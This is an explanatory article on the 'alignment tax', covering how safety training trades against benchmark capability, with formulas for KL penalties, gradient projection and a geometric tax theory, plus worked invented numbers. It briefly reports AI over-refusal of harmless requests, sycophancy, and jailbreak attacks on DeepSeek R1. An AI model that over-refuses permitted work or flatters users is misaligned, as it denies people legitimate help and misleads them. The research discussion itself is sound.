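# Should alignment methods be judged by how well they preserve a base model's capabilities?

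## What it means to make a model safer while holding its capabilities fixed

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, this includes safety training, which is extra training that makes a model less likely to help with a crime, produce abuse or give dangerous advice. Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or translation. Many researchers therefore try to make a model safer while keeping its scores on general tests within a small margin of where they started.

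### How developers build a model

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model in the strict sense. It has learned grammar, facts and code, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the base model GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions like it, including one about getting away with murder.

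Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes safety training as well as instruction tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good answers, and preference training, in which the model learns to produce the kinds of answers that people ranked highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put post-training at under 2% of the computing power and data used for pretraining, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. But improvements in capability now come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. So the model that a safety researcher starts with has often already had a good deal of post-training, though many papers still call it the "base model".

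During preference training, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for drifting away from it. They usually measure drift with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over outputs is from another. For a prompt x and possible answers y, it is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the answers that the new model π gives. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability.

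Staying close to a reference model is different from staying capable. Researchers check capability by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking. The tasks include school mathematics problems, exam questions across many subjects, and small programs to write.

### What a test score can and cannot separate

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone prompts it competently or trains it to try, while its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express this distinction mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. For a capability, they give the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's capability level, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. More capability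 therefore never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply this rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity lies within a certain band.

One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle bet is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model chooses the $500 bet and an over-cautious one takes the $10, but a model could make either mistake without being bad at arithmetic.

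Willingness to refuse looks like a propensity of this kind. A model that refuses too seldom will help with harmful requests, while one that refuses too often will decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones (over-refusal). On a benchmark, a refused biology question and a wrongly answered one both score zero, so a lower score after safety training could mean that the model lost some knowledge of biology or only that it refuses more questions about it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this mixing of propensity with capability and refusal among the weaknesses of current propensity tests. They also found that capability and propensity together predicted a model's results better than either did alone.

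The same uncertainty arises when developers want to get rid of a skill. Suppression makes a model stop showing a capability, while removal leaves the model without it even under determined attempts to bring it out. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills from an already trained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression, because the model no longer produces the material under standard prompts but adversarial prompts may still recover it. The survey reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the material, and treats achieving this as an unsolved problem. *SoK* (2025), another survey of unlearning, notes that true removal is difficult partly because it often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale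 and may damage the model's other uses.

Researchers also disagree about when a capability counts as removed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) considers a capability erased if no prompt, password or trigger can restore it while the model's weights are unchanged. Two well-known unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, meet this definition. But the paper acknowledges that light further training can restore some of what they removed, so they don't meet a stricter definition that requires removal to survive such training.

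### The alignment tax

What a model loses in becoming safer is commonly called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The *Alignment Tax* page on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing about alignment appeared, defines it broadly as any disadvantage of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one, including extra developer time and computing power. In papers on safety training, the term mostly means lost performance.

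Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, raised the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They tested this with a mild intervention, a long prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and compared the scores of models of different sizes with and without it. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt lowered the scores of the small models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language benchmark, it lowered scores slightly at every size. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", though later discussion mostly omits the word "bonuses". Askell and colleagues also warned that heavier interventions than a prompt might reduce capabilities more.

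Preference training is a heavier intervention, and a few months later Ouyang and colleagues measured its effect on capabilities. They trained GPT-3 first on written demonstrations and then on people's rankings of its answers. People much preferred the new model's answers, but several benchmark scores fell. The researchers then tried mixing some of the original pretraining text into the last stage of training. The scores below are for the largest model, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

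| Test | GPT-3 | After preference training | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

The remedy only slightly reduced people's preference for the model's answers. Strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model, worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength on a smaller version of the model, but performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered.

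With no solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 and recovered only to 15.23, so the alignment tax for the same model on the same test was either small or very large depending on how the testers prompted it. DROP marks an answer by its overlap with a short expected one, so the trained model may still have been able to find the answers but stopped giving them in that form. Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model mainly to be helpful to the user rather than to refuse harmful requests, and the finished model, InstructGPT, answered the grocery-store question with a paragraph of tips. The best-known early measurement of an alignment tax therefore shows how much a model's scores fell when it was trained to follow instructions.

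Later papers gave formulas for the tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards. The tax is negative if the score rises, which would be Askell's bonus. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which studies models that reason step by step before answering, counts only losses, so the tax is zero if reasoning performance holds or improves. Neither formula shows why a score fell. Sun and colleagues focus on safety updates that disturb the parameters behind older skills, but they also name other possible causes, including badly calibrated refusals and benchmarks that are sensitive to small changes.

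### The tax as a constraint

If the tax is a number, a researcher can put a ceiling on it. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem in a form that fits a large part of this literature:

π\*_aligned = arg min over π_θ of L(π_θ; D_S)

subject to Perf_G(π_θ) ≥ Perf_G(π_base) − ε

Here π_θ is a language model, which assigns probabilities to possible answers, and θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D_S is a dataset for safety training. L is the safety loss, which measures how badly the model behaves on that data, so a lower loss means a safer model. "Arg min" means the model with the smallest loss, which is called π\*_aligned. Perf_G is performance on general tasks, π_base is the model before safety training, and the tolerance ε, which cannot be negative, is the largest drop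 in performance that the researcher will accept.

Rearranging the terms gives Perf_G(π_base) − Perf_G(π_θ) ≤ ε. The left side is the alignment tax as Sun and colleagues define it, so the tax must not exceed the tolerance ε. This excludes any model with a larger tax, however safe it is. The remaining models are ranked by safety alone, so the safest is preferred even if its tax equals ε.

Training seldom enforces the goal of fixed capabilities directly. Running a full set of benchmarks after every small update would take too much compute, and most benchmark scores don't vary smoothly with the model's weights, so gradient descent can't optimize them directly. Researchers use proxies instead, such as the filter that Niu and colleagues apply to each safety update.

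Writing the goal this way settles four things before any training begins.

Niu and colleagues measure every loss relative to a baseline model, π_base. They introduce it as unaligned, but in their experiments it is Llama3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already post-trained by their developers. Before the new safety training, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to only 1.36% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

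Perf_G represents everything a model can do outside the safety data as a single number, although the paper's own evaluation reports seven benchmarks separately, covering general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code. Somebody has to decide which tests go into the number and how to weight them. If the number is an average, a gain in code can hide a loss in mathematics.

Training reduces harm as far as the limit on capability allows, but the formula sets no maximum acceptable level of harm. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reverses this arrangement by setting a tolerance on the probability that a model reveals unwanted knowledge, while asking that overall capability stay roughly the same.

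And there is the tolerance itself. The formula needs a value for ε and contains nothing that would supply one.

### Four invented models

This example uses invented models and numbers to show the effect of these choices. A developer starts with model A and produces three safer versions. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and the capability score is its average on general benchmarks, out of 100.

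| Model | Harmful-answer rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| A (the start) | 20% | 80 |
| B | 5% | 79.5 |
| C | 1% | 77 |
| D | 0.1% | 70 |

Each step down the table increases safety but reduces capability, so all four lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Choosing among them requires another criterion.

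If the developer sets ε = 1, the lowest acceptable score is 79. A and B meet this threshold, but C and D do not. B is safer than A, so the rule selects B. C would qualify with a tolerance of 3, and D with a tolerance of 10.

Out of a thousand harmful requests, A complies with 200, B with 50, C with 10 and D with 1. Choosing B over C keeps 2.5 points of capability and accepts 40 more harmful answers per thousand. The table does not show what those 40 answers contain, or whether the 2.5 points reflect lost mathematical ability, lost knowledge of how to culture a pathogen, or a habit of refusing to help with chemistry homework. The rule picks B in all of these cases, though B may not be the right choice in all of them.

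## How training methods hold capabilities fixed

Training methods most commonly limit how far the model's output probabilities move from their starting values, as a proxy for keeping benchmark scores fixed. More recent methods filter each update to the model's parameters.

### The KL penalty

Preference training usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns from people's rankings to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

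maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the new model's answers, π_ref is the reference model, and β, a positive number, sets the price of drifting away from it. They give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the new model producing the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Keeping up scores on general tests is not among their reasons, although developers often use the penalty for that too.

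The best possible model under this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the solution.

Each answer's new probability is therefore its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If all the answers to a physics question earn the same reward, the model answers that question as it did before, and in this sense the penalty preserves capabilities. But the formula applies to harmful answers too, and because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, any answer that the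 reference model could give remains possible. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explicitly assumes that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

Take an invented harmful request with three possible answers. A refusal earns a reward of 1, and both harmful answers earn 0.

| Answer | Reference model | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
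| Refusal | 80% | 96.7% | 99.999% |
| Vague harmful answer | 15% | 2.5% | 0.0009% |
| Detailed harmful answer | 5% | 0.8% | 0.0003% |

At β = 0.5, the refusal's weight is 0.8 × exp(2), about 5.91, and the harmful answers' weights stay at 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing each weight by the total, 6.11, gives the middle column. The vague answer is still three times as likely as the detailed one, and someone who asks 100 times has a 56% chance of getting the detailed answer at least once.

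Lowering β makes harmful answers much rarer, but because the same β applies to all of the model's behavior, it also weakens the protection for skills worth keeping. If the reward model mistakenly scores a good physics answer 0.1 too low, that answer's odds against other answers fall by 18% at β = 0.5 and by 63% at β = 0.1.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Rafailov and colleagues also developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims for it without a separate reward model. DPO takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, still measuring both against the reference model. Several of the experiments below use DPO.

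### Replay and weight averaging

Replay means mixing earlier or more general training data into the new training, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Thorough replay is hard because pretraining data is vast and often not public. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as preference-training data, which was still only about 0.01% of the original text.

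Weight averaging, a much simpler remedy, did better than replay on two of three benchmarks. It combines the parameters from before preference training, θ₀, with those from after it, θ, to give (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where α is between 0 and 1. This requires no further training. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters, and several other methods. All the methods reduced the alignment tax but lost some reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off almost everywhere. Choosing a separate α for each block of layers improved the trade-off further.

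### Filtering the gradient

Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters against its gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Sun and colleagues object that KL penalties and replay are soft constraints, which shrink or dilute the whole safety update without isolating the part that interferes with other skills. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), removes that part before each step.

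It starts with M small sets of general data. Let L_i be the loss on set i and g_i its gradient. For a small change Δθ in the parameters,

L_i(θ + Δθ) ≈ L_i(θ) + g_i · Δθ

so to first order the loss stays where it is if g_i · Δθ = 0, that is, if the change is perpendicular to g_i. To protect every set at once, the change must be perpendicular to all the directions that the g_i span. If u₁, u₂ and so on are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions, the filtered safety gradient and the new update are

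g̃ = g_safe − Σ_j (g_safe · u_j) u_j  and  θ ← θ − η g̃

where η is the step size. Sun and colleagues prove that no other permitted direction lowers the safety loss faster. The proof splits g_safe into a part inside the protected directions and a part perpendicular to them. A permitted step is perpendicular to the first part, so only the second can contribute, and the best step runs straight against it.

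Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). The overlap is 3, so the filter subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). With learning rate η, an unfiltered step lowers the safety loss by about η(3² + 4²) = 25η, and the filtered step lowers it by about 16η, or 64% as much. If the protected direction were (0.6, 0.8), the filter would remove the whole gradient, because the two are parallel.

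The filter blocks movement in both directions along (1, 0), so it also removes changes that would have improved the protected skill. *SAVeR²* also uses projection, but it lets reasoning improve while guaranteeing that, to first order, reasoning doesn't get worse.

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The safety data were 10,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones for the protected directions. The table shows Qwen's scores after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the refusals. StrongReject measures how well a model resists attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and AdvGLUE tests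 language understanding on deliberately altered text. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.83 | 3.33 | 64.33 | 77.55 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 | 69.48 |
| with weight averaging | 66.65 | 2.24 | 61.74 | 73.82 |
| with replay of 10,000 general examples | 70.38 | 3.47 | 53.42 | 75.35 |
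| with OGPSA | 87.37 | 3.61 | 63.03 | 69.72 |

Averaging and replay each lost 20 points or more on StrongReject. Projection lost three and returned SimpleQA and IFEval scores to roughly their starting levels, but it recovered almost none of the eight points lost on AdvGLUE. It was less effective at protecting IFEval on Llama, where the score fell from 67.28 to 57.12 with plain fine-tuning and to 60.26 with projection. Training took just under three hours with projection, compared with under two for plain fine-tuning and more than four for replay.

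The model could answer only about one SimpleQA question in 30 to begin with, so the gap between 3.33 and 3.61 means little. The fall to 0.79 is proportionally large, but every safety example taught the model to refuse, and a refusal scores zero on SimpleQA. Projection may have preserved the model's knowledge, its willingness to answer, or some of both.

### Which skills survive

Sun and colleagues then varied the reference data, keeping everything else about the training of Qwen the same.

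| Reference data | SimpleQA, fine-tuning | IFEval, fine-tuning | SimpleQA, DPO | IFEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 57.30 | 1.57 | 63.22 |
| Helpful answers | 1.16 | 58.04 | 1.94 | 62.48 |
| Truthful answers | 3.70 | 62.85 | 3.17 | 61.74 |
| Both | 3.61 | 63.03 | 3.35 | 63.40 |

When the reference data contained only helpful answers, the model still lost about 65% of its original score on factual questions after fine-tuning and about 42% after DPO. With truthful answers instead, it kept its original factual score, but under DPO it followed instructions slightly worse than with no protection. Using both sets gave the best balance under DPO. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference data should match the skills a developer wants to keep.

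Another of their experiments suggests a looser match between the reference data and the skills it preserves. When they replaced both sets with 200 school mathematics problems, the model scored 3.44 on SimpleQA and 60.63 on IFEval after fine-tuning, although the problems test neither trivia nor obedience to formatting rules. The mathematics problems may have helped because, like the truthful examples, they have definite correct answers. The choice of reference data clearly changed which skills survived, but a developer could not have predicted the result from the data's subject matter.

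### Fixing each layer's outputs

Niu and colleagues use a stricter filter in their method, NSPO (null-space constrained policy optimization). Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take one such matrix, W, and run some general-purpose text through the model. Collect the inputs that reach W in a matrix K, with one column for each word fragment. The layer's outputs are then WK. If safety training adds a change Δ for which ΔK = 0, then

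(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer's outputs on that text are the same as before. If this holds for every matrix that training changes, each layer hands the next one the inputs it would have received anyway, so the model's predictions on the sampled text don't change either.

To find the permitted changes, Niu and colleagues compute KKᵀ, which is much smaller than K but rules out the same changes. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how heavily the sampled text uses the corresponding direction. Real data rarely gives eigenvalues of exactly zero, so they keep the directions whose eigenvalues fall below a small cut-off and project every safety gradient onto them. As a result, the equation holds only approximately.

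As an example with the earlier numbers, suppose W has one row and two columns, and the sampled text produces the single input (1, 0). A gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), so the output for (1, 0) does not change, whatever the step size. The output for (0.6, 0.8), an input the sample did not include, changes by 3.2 times the step size.

OGPSA keeps the average loss on each reference set steady, while NSPO is designed to keep every output steady for every sampled token. NSPO's stricter constraint leaves fewer directions in which training can change the model. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of sampled texts from about 500 to 2,000, general scores improved but safety tended to get worse, because the larger sample ruled out more of these directions.

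They also compared projection directly with the KL penalty. All three versions used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Llama-Guard-4-12B, a classifier that screens text for harmful content, supplied the scores. With neither projection nor the penalty, the models became much safer but lost a good deal of general capability. With the penalty, they kept their capabilities but gained far less safety. With projection instead, they did well on both. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty works against safety training because it pulls the model back towards a less safe reference model, as the formula for π\* implies.

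This is good evidence that projection beat one particular KL penalty, but weaker evidence about KL penalties in general, since a lighter or heavier one would have produced a different trade-off. The paper is also inconsistent about the penalty's weight, giving β as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in the table of settings. This hundredfold difference matters a great deal because the reward is divided by β inside an exponential.

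### What the proofs guarantee

Both sets of proofs cover only the sampled data. Neither bounds Perf_G, the general performance in the constraint Niu and colleagues start from, so neither guarantees that training preserves a skill the sample doesn't exercise.

OGPSA's guarantee is also local. It holds only for small steps from the current parameters, and the protected directions change as the parameters move. Sun and colleagues recomputed these directions every 30 steps during fine-tuning. When they computed them only once, SimpleQA ended at 1.02 and IFEval at 58.04, barely better than with no projection. NSPO's preservation result doesn't depend on small steps, but its safety result does. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the filtered gradient won't increase the safety loss, but the step may not decrease the loss either, because the whole gradient could lie in the protected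 directions.

A deeper problem with first-order guarantees is that they ignore curvature. Suppose the loss on some skill is 50x², where x is one parameter, and the model is already at the best point, x = 0. The gradient there is zero, so a filter based on it removes nothing, but a safety update that moves x by 0.1 still raises the loss by 0.5. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that curvature often dominates forgetting when the starting model is already close to a local optimum. *SAVeR²* acknowledges this gap in its own guarantee, which bounds the total loss of reasoning ability by second-order terms that add up over training.

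In the experiments in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), overlap between old and new gradients accounted for a negligible amount of the forgetting, and curvature for a considerable amount. Gradient projection still reduced forgetting, mainly because it also steered updates away from high-curvature directions. If the same is true of safety training, projection works largely for a reason that its first-order derivation leaves out. It also can't be relied on to keep training out of sensitive directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety, and proves that under its assumptions curvature moves training into the sensitive directions even if the first update hardly touches them.

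*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the tax to training on answers that the model would not have written itself, a cause that may have little to do with the direction of updates. Imitating such an answer changes how the model writes every part of it, including parts that have no bearing on safety. The paper's remedy is to have the model write its own answers and to concentrate corrections on the short stretches that matter for safety.

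### When the tax is unavoidable

Projection works only if a model can become safer without moving in the protected directions. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of how much room there is. It assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers. Let v be the direction, of length 1, in which that activity becomes safer, and let each capability have a direction of its own. Training shifts the activity by some amount δ, and a KL penalty limits the length of δ to a budget B. Young defines the tax rate as

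τ = ‖P_C v‖²

where P_C v is the part of v that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. If τ = 0, safety is perpendicular to every capability and costs nothing. If τ = 1, holding every capability exactly fixed leaves no room for any gain in safety. In between, the largest gain at no cost to capability is B√(1 − τ).

In the two-parameter example, the safety gradient (3, 4) has length 5, and its component along the protected direction is 3. The overlap is 0.6, τ is 0.36, and the free gain is 0.8B. The earlier 64% was lower because projection also shortened the step, whereas Young compares shifts of equal length.

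For a single capability at angle α to safety, the best available combinations of safety gain ΔS and capability change ΔC lie on the curve

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If B = 1 and the two directions conflict, with cos α = −0.6, the largest possible safety gain is 1, and achieving it lowers capability by 0.6. The largest gain with no capability loss is 0.8. Allowing a capability loss of 0.1 raises this to about 0.86.

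If cos α were +0.6, the largest safety gain would come with a capability gain of 0.6, yet τ would still be 0.36 because squaring the overlap discards its sign. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires capability loss, but on this curve that is true only when the directions conflict. So τ measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and one also needs the sign of cos α to tell whether a safety gain comes with a capability loss or gain.

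Young then asks what happens as models grow. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features have to overlap a little. Young splits the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

R(d) comes from this crowding. If m′ unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, R(d) is about m′/d. Forty such capabilities would add 0.01 to the tax rate of a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.005 with 8,000. R(d) approaches zero as models grow, provided that the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. τ₀ comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink as models grow. A capability with an intrinsic overlap of 0.3 with safety adds 0.09 to the tax rate of a model of any size. Young suggests that such capabilities include persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does,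 and advanced chemistry. The tax from arithmetic and translation should fade as models grow.

### What researchers have tested

Young reports no experiments and declines to count the success of null-space projection or weight averaging as evidence, since any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit those results. The paper instead makes four predictions, two of which have been partly checked.

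One implication is that developers can measure each skill's overlap with safety before safety training begins, and use it to rank skills by how much they will degrade. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measured the overlap between the direction for reasoning quality and the direction for refusal. Its average size across layers was about 0.13, which in Young's terms is a tax rate of under 2%. This is consistent with most of a model's reasoning being separable from its refusals, but the measurement covers only one skill, so it doesn't test a ranking.

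*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured losses on three skills, though without measuring any directions in advance. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO on questions about financial filings, adding a term to keep the preferred answers likely. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from a document, 3.52 points at writing calls to software tools, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. Young's theory would lead us to expect such uneven losses. But the training targeted style and correct tool use, with no safety data, and Yuan regards the link as untested beyond these three tasks. The study also shows that a marking rule can easily create an apparent tax. Midway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching and 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer.

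The prediction about size has mixed support. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the OLMo and Gemma families. Post-training widened the gap in uncertainty between models and human writers, but less so for larger models. Uncertainty in fiction is very different from a benchmark score, however. Sun and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 are more relevant, although they weren't testing Young's theory. After DPO without projection, the loss on IFEval shrank from 6.5 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 7 billion. After supervised fine-tuning, the losses at those sizes were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. Benchmark losses also depend on how far training moves each model, so we can't tell from either pattern whether τ itself falls, and three sizes are too few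 to show a plateau.

The remaining two predictions appear to be untested. One is that layer-by-layer weight averaging should beat uniform averaging by the largest margin when the angle between safety and capability varies most between layers. The other is that holding a capability fixed can make two safety goals easier to reach together. Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness are unrelated overall (their directions are perpendicular), but better reasoning raises one and lowers the other, with overlaps of 0.5 and −0.5. With reasoning held fixed, the correlation between the two goals rises from 0 to 0.33, because training can no longer improve one and worsen the other by changing how the model reasons.

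The theory also takes the safety direction v as given. Young points out that if v captures only a measurable proxy for safety, a model could move far along it, lose little capability, and still not be safe. The theory averages over ordinary inputs, and Young expects the alignment tax to be higher for a model that has to stay safe when someone is searching for inputs that make it fail.

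## The arguments for holding capabilities fixed

Researchers give three main reasons for limiting how much capability a model may lose in safety training. Developers might not use a safety method that makes their models noticeably worse. If general capability changes along with safety, it is hard to tell what the safety method achieved. And without a limit on capability loss, a model that refuses every request would count as perfectly safe.

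### Developers may not adopt a costly method

In a 2019 talk quoted on Wiktionary, Christiano said he might compromise on alignment if an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants were less competent. According to LessWrong, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no alignment tax, but at the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of a system's performance and people must choose between an unaligned system and none. For cases in between, Christiano says companies and governments can become more willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

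Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by alignment training, because it "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable". The argument assumes that users can easily switch models, that they care more about the lost capability than about the added safety, and that some rival will skip the safety method. If all three are true, a developer whose safety method reduces capability loses customers to that rival, and the method protects few people.

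Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this concern into two criteria. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) equates competitiveness with not imposing too much alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current research and counts both a method's complexity and any lost capability as part of the tax.

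Hubinger's criteria compare a system with its rivals, while the usual constraint compares a model with its own starting point. Suppose a model scores 80 and its best rival scores 76. Safety training that lowers the model's score by 3 points leaves it ahead, but if the rival also scores 80, the same training puts it behind. The adoption argument therefore supports a tolerance that shrinks as the developer's lead shrinks, rather than the same small ε for everyone.

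The argument also treats capability as a single quantity, but customers buy particular skills. A company that pays for a coding assistant may not notice that the assistant has become worse at poetry. Some constraints even add commercial value. Post-training greatly narrows the range of text a model produces, and most customers prefer the narrower model because it is more reliable. Nobody today needs an AI that can plan millions of years ahead, so a developer could give up that ability without losing customers.

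Another objection is that a small loss of capability drives customers away only in a fiercely competitive market, and a few large, cautious companies might easily accept one. Governments can also require every developer to accept the loss, just as they impose safety requirements on nuclear power.

Competition in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the objection about slack in the market more than any other. OpenAI released o1, the first large reasoning model, in September 2024. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Safety Tax* that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1's benchmark performance in January 2025 with R1, a model anyone could download. They also cite a security test in which automatically generated attacks on R1 succeeded every time. So a rival with weak safeguards caught up with a leading developer in about four months.

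This doesn't show that safety training drives customers away. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest came from companies active in this competition, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

The other objections have held up better. Customers still buy particular skills. Developers now sell agents that work unattended for hours, so planning ahead is worth more than it was a few years ago, but there is still no market for plans that span millennia. A government mandate can keep rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping safety work, though competition from downloadable foreign models makes it harder to enforce. The adoption argument still supports protecting skills whose loss would drive customers away, but it gives little reason to protect the other skills that count toward a general benchmark average.

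### Separating safety from general progress

A new training method might raise a model's safety test score by making the model safer or by making it better at tests of every kind. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call the second effect a capabilities externality. They argue that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents but do more damage if misused. A rise in both safety and capabilities scores therefore doesn't show that total risk has fallen. They recommend that researchers measure both and show that safety improved by more than it would have by default. They recommend that more cautious researchers use methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

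Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They put 26 chat models' scores on a dozen general benchmarks onto the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then checked how well the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model.

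| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get around refusals | −31.4% |
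| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. A company could train a bigger model, report a better ETHICS score, and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

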